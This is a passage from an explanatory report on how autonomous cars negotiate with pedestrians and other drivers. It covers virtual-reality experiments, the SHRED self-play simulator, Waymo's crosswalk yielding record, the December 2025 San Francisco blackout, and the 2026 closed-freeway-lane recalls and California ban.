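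Camara and Fox call deliberate collisions unethical and look for milder penalties that a car could impose more often, such as sounding the horn, spraying water or driving uncomfortably close. By the same inequality, a penalty as unpleasant as waiting 10 seconds would deter someone from saving 5 seconds only if the car imposed it at least half the time. Driving close leaves little room for error, because people's personal space extends to about 1.2 metres, which a car at 5 m/s covers in a quarter of a second. At a crosswalk, the car would also be punishing pedestrians who have the right of way.

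### Experiments in virtual reality

Camara, Dickinson and Fox let people in virtual-reality headsets cross in front of a car that played sequential chicken. The car slowed down to yield but never stopped, because the model requires every encounter to end.

| Setting | Participants | Car's lowest speed | Pedestrian crossed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 11 | 15 km/h | 6 of 55 |
| Road, with the car's settings adjusted to taste | 9 | 15 km/h | 12 of 130 |
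| Park path, smaller vehicle | 6 | 4 km/h | 30 of 88 |

The researchers attribute the bolder crossing in the park to the car's lower speed, although the setting and vehicle also changed. In all three experiments, the payoffs that best fitted people's behaviour assigned a penalty of 330 to a collision and zero value to saved time. An infinite penalty would have fitted almost as well. The participants had no reason to hurry, which may explain the zero value. In earlier laboratory versions, where people walked towards each other, the fitted payoffs valued time above avoiding a collision, so these estimates vary too much with the setting to be a good basis for programming a car.

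The experiments also can't test Millard-Ball's prediction. Camara and colleagues did not tell participants that the car was autonomous, and it never stopped for them, so they could not learn to rely on it to stop.

### SHRED: pedestrians that learn

A simulator can supply far more encounters than a laboratory. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained cars, pedestrians and cyclists together by self-play, without recordings of human movement. Gigaflow also used one policy for all road users, but its pedestrians moved like small cars, whereas SHRED gives each type its own controls, rewards and destinations.

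| | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 12 changes in acceleration | 49 combinations of acceleration and turning, plus an instant stop | 49 combinations of acceleration and steering |
| Collision penalty | 2 to 4, plus 0.1 per m/s | 0.5 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Destinations | Along the lanes | Across a crosswalk or along the road's edge | Along the lanes |

Every road user earns a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, and the simulator then sets a new destination, so encounters can last longer than in short recordings. The three types share the part of the network that interprets the scene, but each has its own memory, action and critic components. As in Gigaflow, road users know their own reward weights but not anyone else's. Some also cannot see their own destination.

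A car's collision penalty doubles when it hits a pedestrian, so a car with a weight of 3 loses at least 6, while the pedestrian loses at most 2. This reverses the real stakes and should make the cars more willing to give way. But none of the listed rewards is for yielding itself, so a car that drives past someone waiting at a crosswalk loses nothing. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that right-of-way conventions may not emerge if the rewards leave them out.

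Pedestrians lose between 0.5 and 2 in reward for each second they spend on the road outside a crosswalk. Crossing a 7-metre road at 2 m/s takes 3.5 seconds, so a pedestrian who jaywalks across it loses at least 1.75, more than the reward for reaching the destination. The researchers intended some jaywalking, but with these penalties it seems to consist mostly of pedestrians cutting across corners. The cars may have met few people dashing out in the middle of a block.

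On the 2023 version of the Waymo Sim Agents benchmark, SHRED scored 0.631 for realism and Gigaflow, whose pedestrians follow a script, scored 0.619. On the 2024 version, SHRED scored 0.721, just above SPACeR (0.717) and below SMART (0.752), both of which learned from recordings. When the researchers gave all three types of road user the same motion, rewards and network components, SHRED's score fell to 0.686. The score for cars fell the most, from 0.742 to 0.699, while the score for pedestrians fell from 0.724 to 0.708.

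The researchers also trained a car among scripted pedestrians, with no cyclists, using the same maps and car rewards. On the 80 standard scenes of the InterPlan planning benchmark, which include jaywalkers and blocked lanes, this car scored 54.19 and SHRED's car scored 67.50. The gap was smaller on the larger set of 335 scenes, where the scores were 66.65 and 70.14. Some of SHRED's gain may come from training with cyclists. The comparison also leaves out the *TerraZero* policy of Wu and colleagues, from the same company, which scored 70.87 on the standard set after training with scripted hazards that included jaywalkers. A good set of scripts may therefore work as well as pedestrians that learn.

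*SHRED* doesn't report how often cars yield at crosswalks or collide with pedestrians. The benchmark scores can't replace these rates. A nuPlan-style score penalises collisions and close passes, so a car can probably earn full marks without ever yielding to pedestrians waiting at the kerb.

### What a car learns from each kind of pedestrian

A scripted pedestrian who follows a fixed path never reacts to the car. Engineers can make these pedestrians step out as suddenly and as often as they like, and a car trained with them learns to brake in time. But the car can't learn that slowing early encourages someone to cross, or that some people would rather wait.

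Pedestrians replayed from recordings hesitate and walk as real people do but, like replayed cars, never react to the policy's car. Suppose a woman waited at the kerb because the recorded car didn't stop. In the replay she keeps waiting, however long the policy's car stops for her, so yielding loses time and gains nothing. If the recorded driver did stop, she walks out at the recorded time and the policy's car has to stop too. In both cases the policy does best by copying the original driver, including any failure to yield.

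Simulated pedestrians that learn can react to a car, so the car can learn how its own movement affects them. The danger is that they adapt to the cars they meet. If the cars drive aggressively, pedestrians learn to wait, and the cars then learn that pedestrians wait. This convention is stable but may be the opposite of the legal one, as it often was among the Tartu cars. The only check on whether simulated pedestrians make the same choices as real people is the realism benchmark, which measures how well whole trajectories match recordings.

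### What driverless cars do at real crosswalks

There are few measurements of yielding. The best-known test is by Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* journalist, who filmed himself using a marked crosswalk in San Francisco in 2024. In his account, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*, he stepped onto the stripes, looked at the approaching Waymo and waited to see whether it stopped. More than a dozen failed to yield in a week. jmason.ie's *Waymos don't stop for pedestrians* (2025) relays a 70% failure rate and Waymo's reply that its cars follow "social norms".

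If both figures describe the same encounters, there were about 20 of them, and the 95% interval for the rate is roughly 46% to 88%. This shows that failing to yield was common at that crosswalk, but it is weak evidence about other streets, because one person tested one crosswalk on his own route.

CNN (2026) searched more broadly through public records, including calls for service, police reports and city council meetings, and found hundreds of incidents in which confused Waymos put people in potentially dangerous situations. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) also lists lawsuits, city complaints and social media videos among the sources. San Francisco residents described close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users.

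This method identifies the kinds of failure that occur, but not how often. People rarely file a report when a car merely fails to stop, and nobody counted the crossings that went well. Waymo replied that the incidents are a tiny fraction of its rides. Outsiders can't check this for near misses because federal and state rules don't require Waymo to track them fully. Arizona legislators proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill stalled.

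NBC surveyed 30 San Francisco crossing guards in 2024, and nearly a quarter, about seven people, reported close calls with Waymos, according to flyingpenguin's *The Waymo Problem*. The survey does not give a rate of close calls per crossing.

Crash figures look much better for the cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports Waymo's estimate that, through 2025, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. This doesn't contradict Fowler's test, because no crash is recorded when a car drives through a crosswalk and the pedestrian steps back. A car with fast reactions can be very unlikely to hit anyone and still routinely fail to yield to pedestrians who have the right of way.

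### Who bears the risk

A more assertive driving policy saves the passenger time and lets the company complete more rides, but the pedestrian bears most of the physical risk without having agreed to it. The risk is greater for people who can't see the car, move quickly or predict what it will do.

Waymo has tried to make its cars drive more assertively, and The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* links this to their failures to stop for buses. Texas officials documented at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses in one school year, after which Waymo recalled the software (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The timing fits The Verge's explanation but doesn't prove it.

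Yielding to a pedestrian also has risks, but they fall mainly on people in vehicles, who have seat belts and crumple zones to protect them. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian in Denver in August 2026. Police cited the driver for following too closely.

This difference is one reason to make pedestrian priority a fixed constraint rather than a term in the reward. A reward term sets a price. If failing to yield costs 2 and each second of waiting costs 0.1, a car facing a steady stream of people should give up after 20 seconds and push through. Raising the price only lengthens the wait. Under a constraint, the car must stop for anyone on the crosswalk or stepping onto it, provided that

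$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the crosswalk, $v$ the car's speed and $b$ a comfortable deceleration, ignoring reaction time. With $b$ = 3 m/s², the car needs about 21 metres at 25 mph and 41 metres at 35 mph. If someone steps out closer than that, the car brakes harder. Where parked vehicles hide the kerb, it has to approach slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see.

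The constraint also determines which equilibrium is chosen, because the pedestrian always leads. It needs an exception for people who stand at the kerb without crossing or wave the car through, since otherwise both would wait. Once someone has stayed still for a few seconds, the car could creep forward and stop again if they move. The rule wouldn't cover every case. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries according to the NTSB, the US crash investigator. Flyingpenguin reports that police placed the student outside the crosswalk. Away from crosswalks, the car still has to avoid hitting people, but that depends more on speed and visibility than on priority.

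The main argument against the constraint is still Millard-Ball's, that cars could barely move where people cross constantly. Cities already handle busy crossings with human drivers by installing signals, which limit the wait on both sides. If they did the same for autonomous cars, cities would decide how to divide the time, rather than companies through their choice of reward weights.

Simulation could also show how large the problem is. Chen and colleagues' ramp cars used action masking to rule out impossible moves, and the same technique could stop SHRED's cars from entering an occupied crosswalk during training. The simulated pedestrians would then learn that cars always stop, and researchers could measure how much more often pedestrians step out and how much traffic slows.

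## Waymo's robotaxis at dark signals and closed lanes

The researchers in the earlier sections could inspect their planners, but they tested them mostly in simulators or on a few vehicles. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, runs thousands of driverless cars on public roads. Regulators and reporters have documented many of the cars' failures, but the company has published little about its driving software. In December 2025 its cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut, and in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways.

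### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday afternoon shortly before Christmas, a failure in PG&E's electricity network put out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights flashing, and some blocked intersections. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday, according to Fortune, or at midday on Sunday, according to The Drive, and resumed it on Sunday evening.

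The cars already had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car at a dark signal sometimes sends Waymo a request for confirmation before proceeding. The blackout caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

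Waymo does not report what share of crossings needed confirmation, how many staff were answering or how long cars waited. The figure of 7,000 therefore shows that its cars could often cross without a working signal, but not how often they got stuck.

A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. If staff can answer ten requests a minute and eight arrive each minute, the queue stays short. If twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a minute, and after half an hour 60 cars are waiting and the last will wait six minutes. Stopped cars may also generate more requests by blocking the cars behind them. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that images from that day showed some robotaxis blocking others. He suggested that poor handling of the queue could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

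The standstills looked like mutual yielding, which also stopped the scale-model cars running the Nash controller. Waymo said its cars were waiting for an answer from the company, not for another vehicle to move. The two causes look the same on video. One rider who gave up and walked told The Drive that many people were crossing because the lights were out, and thought that the car "just didn't know what to do". If he was right, the crowd may have frozen the planner or prompted the request for help. Waymo's explanation does not mention pedestrians.

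### The software change and the critics

Waymo responded with an update that tells its cars about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. It has not published what makes a car ask for help, but Bayes' rule shows why this information could reduce the need. Suppose a car estimates a 90% chance that a signal is out, rather than hidden or misread, and asks for help unless it is 99% sure. If a reported power cut in the area is 20 times as likely when the signal is out as when it is not, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to 180 to 1, or 99.4%, and the car proceeds without asking.

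Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks. Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment and says it is now adapting them to a larger fleet. It has not reported how often staff overruled a car, a figure that would show how much safety the checks provided.

Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the scale of the disruption was concerning. Smith questioned whether cars that stop like this meet the industry's definition of fully self-reliant. Under the SAE J3016 standard, a level 4 system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a safe stopped state, without human help, while a level 3 system may need a person to take over. Smith says a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. He wants the standard to set a minimum requirement for a minimal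 risk condition.

Smith also called for emergency plans that assume lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. California's April 2026 rules partly address this. According to Sierra Daily News, they set standards for remote operations staff and let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that autonomous vehicles must leave and may not enter. A car waiting for an answer in a blocked intersection may be unable to leave such a zone.

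### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway problem began months before California's ban. Waymo described the first incidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The table also includes the incidents from the November recall, which Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

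| Date in 2026 | Entries | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed |

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events and again after those in May. On 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall the 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The recall was a software update, so the cars stayed with the company. The update began on 16 June, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and every affected car had the new software by 29 June.

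Waymo named two faults in the June recall. The cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes entered one because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The update improved recognition, gave construction zones more priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a zone.

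The incidents had resumed by October. Wilkins' *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but that three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. These are probably the three that entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and prompted the California DMV to act. In Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a spokesperson dates those entries to 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places them in the previous week, which fits 9 November better.

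Fifteen of the 24 entries in the table are from three days. Cars running the same software would produce this pattern if they met the same cones and made the same mistake, so the seven entries on 18 May may be closer to one error repeated seven times than to seven separate errors. Similarly, the blackout made many cars ask for help at once. Testing cars one at a time will not reveal this problem, because each request is harmless when staff are free to answer.

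The table also doesn't give a failure rate. The June filing omits the distance driven on freeways and refers to "other events" that it doesn't count. Nobody reported a collision or an injury in the closed-lane incidents from October onwards, though construction crews were working in some of the zones the cars entered.

### The ban and the two November recalls

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction covers commercial service and driverless testing, and will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. By 17 November Waymo had stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it offered it: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo operates in 13 areas in total, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving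 cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November. Rivers reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, including the newer sixth generation, which the June recall did not cover.

| Recall | Problem | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Closed lanes (26E086) | Cars may enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them | No final fix as of 30 November; cars stay off freeways |
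| Manual traffic control | Cars may not keep following an officer's signals | Update completed on 6 November |

The second recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had followed an officer's directions at an intersection before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A human driver would normally assume that an instruction to stop still applies when a van passes in front of the officer. A policy without memory, like Gigaflow's, could not do this because it responds only to what it currently observes. It is unknown whether Waymo's car failed for a similar reason.

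Another incident behind the ban was closer to a negotiation between vehicles. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which a patrol car slows a whole freeway by holding back the vehicles behind it. Rivers reports that a Waymo tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. An ordinary planner would tend to pass a slow car with open road ahead of it. Predicting the patrol car's path correctly would not have been enough, because the planner also had to recognise the slow driving as an order to stay behind.

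### Failures to yield, and failures of another kind

Most of these failures did not involve negotiating with other drivers over who goes first. During the blackout, the cars had a rule for the junction, but Waymo said the delays came from confirming that they could use it. In the construction zones, the cars entered closed lanes. No report describes a car losing a merge or a crossing to another driver, and a better equilibrium solver would not obviously have prevented either episode.

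Interaction with other vehicles may still have played a part in the construction-zone incidents. The filing does not identify the "other freeway hazards" that Waymo's cars were avoiding, but if they were vehicles, a car may have entered a closed lane because its planner rated staying close to other traffic as worse.

Waymo's handling of school buses is a clearer example of failing to yield. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that cars stopped for a bus would sometimes start moving again while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The filing also mentions features that keep a Waymo from impeding priority vehicles, so two rules about giving way may have conflicted. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the illegal passes under investigation happened after Waymo said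 it had deployed the remedy. The freeway-closure fault also recurred after a recall meant to fix it.

### What is public about the planner

Waymo has published much research on learning to drive, and several studies in earlier sections used its recorded traffic, its Waymax simulator or its Sim Agents benchmark. In 2018 its researchers Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale described ChauffeurNet, a network that learned to drive by imitating about 30 million recorded examples. Imitation alone was not enough, so they also trained it on artificial mistakes, including collisions and driving off the road, and penalised it for them. In 2022 Yiren Lu and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, with no term for yielding. This reduced failures in the most difficult test scenes by more than 38% compared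 with imitation alone.

In December 2025 Waymo described a large "foundation model" that it uses to build its driving software, a simulator, and a critic that evaluates the driving. Much of the learning therefore happens before the drive. But readers cannot tell from these publications which planner a given car was running in San Francisco or on Route 101, or how much that planner computed on the road. Waymo has published even less about how its cars interact with other road users. It has given its rule for dark signals and appealed to "social norms" in its reply to the crosswalk test, but it has not published the reward or cost that determines when a car waits and when it goes.

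Outsiders therefore cannot attribute the failures to learning or to optimisation. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 8 to passing close to a slow truck and 5 to entering a lane closed by cones, so it enters the lane. If an optimiser on the car uses these penalties, engineers can change one number. A policy trained in simulation with the same penalties may behave the same way, but engineers would have to retrain it. If the car's sensors missed the cones, the planner's choice may have been reasonable given its input. The June remedy changed recognition, priorities and speed, so it fits all three explanations.

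Waymo could separate them by replaying the recorded scenes and changing one component at a time, much as Distelzweig and colleagues did when they replaced BIBeR's predictor and removed its game. Outsiders could do the same only if Waymo released the sensor recordings and the planner's candidate manoeuvres with their scores. Smith asks for less, namely that the company explain what happened and why, admit what it does not yet know, and report when it has made each promised change.
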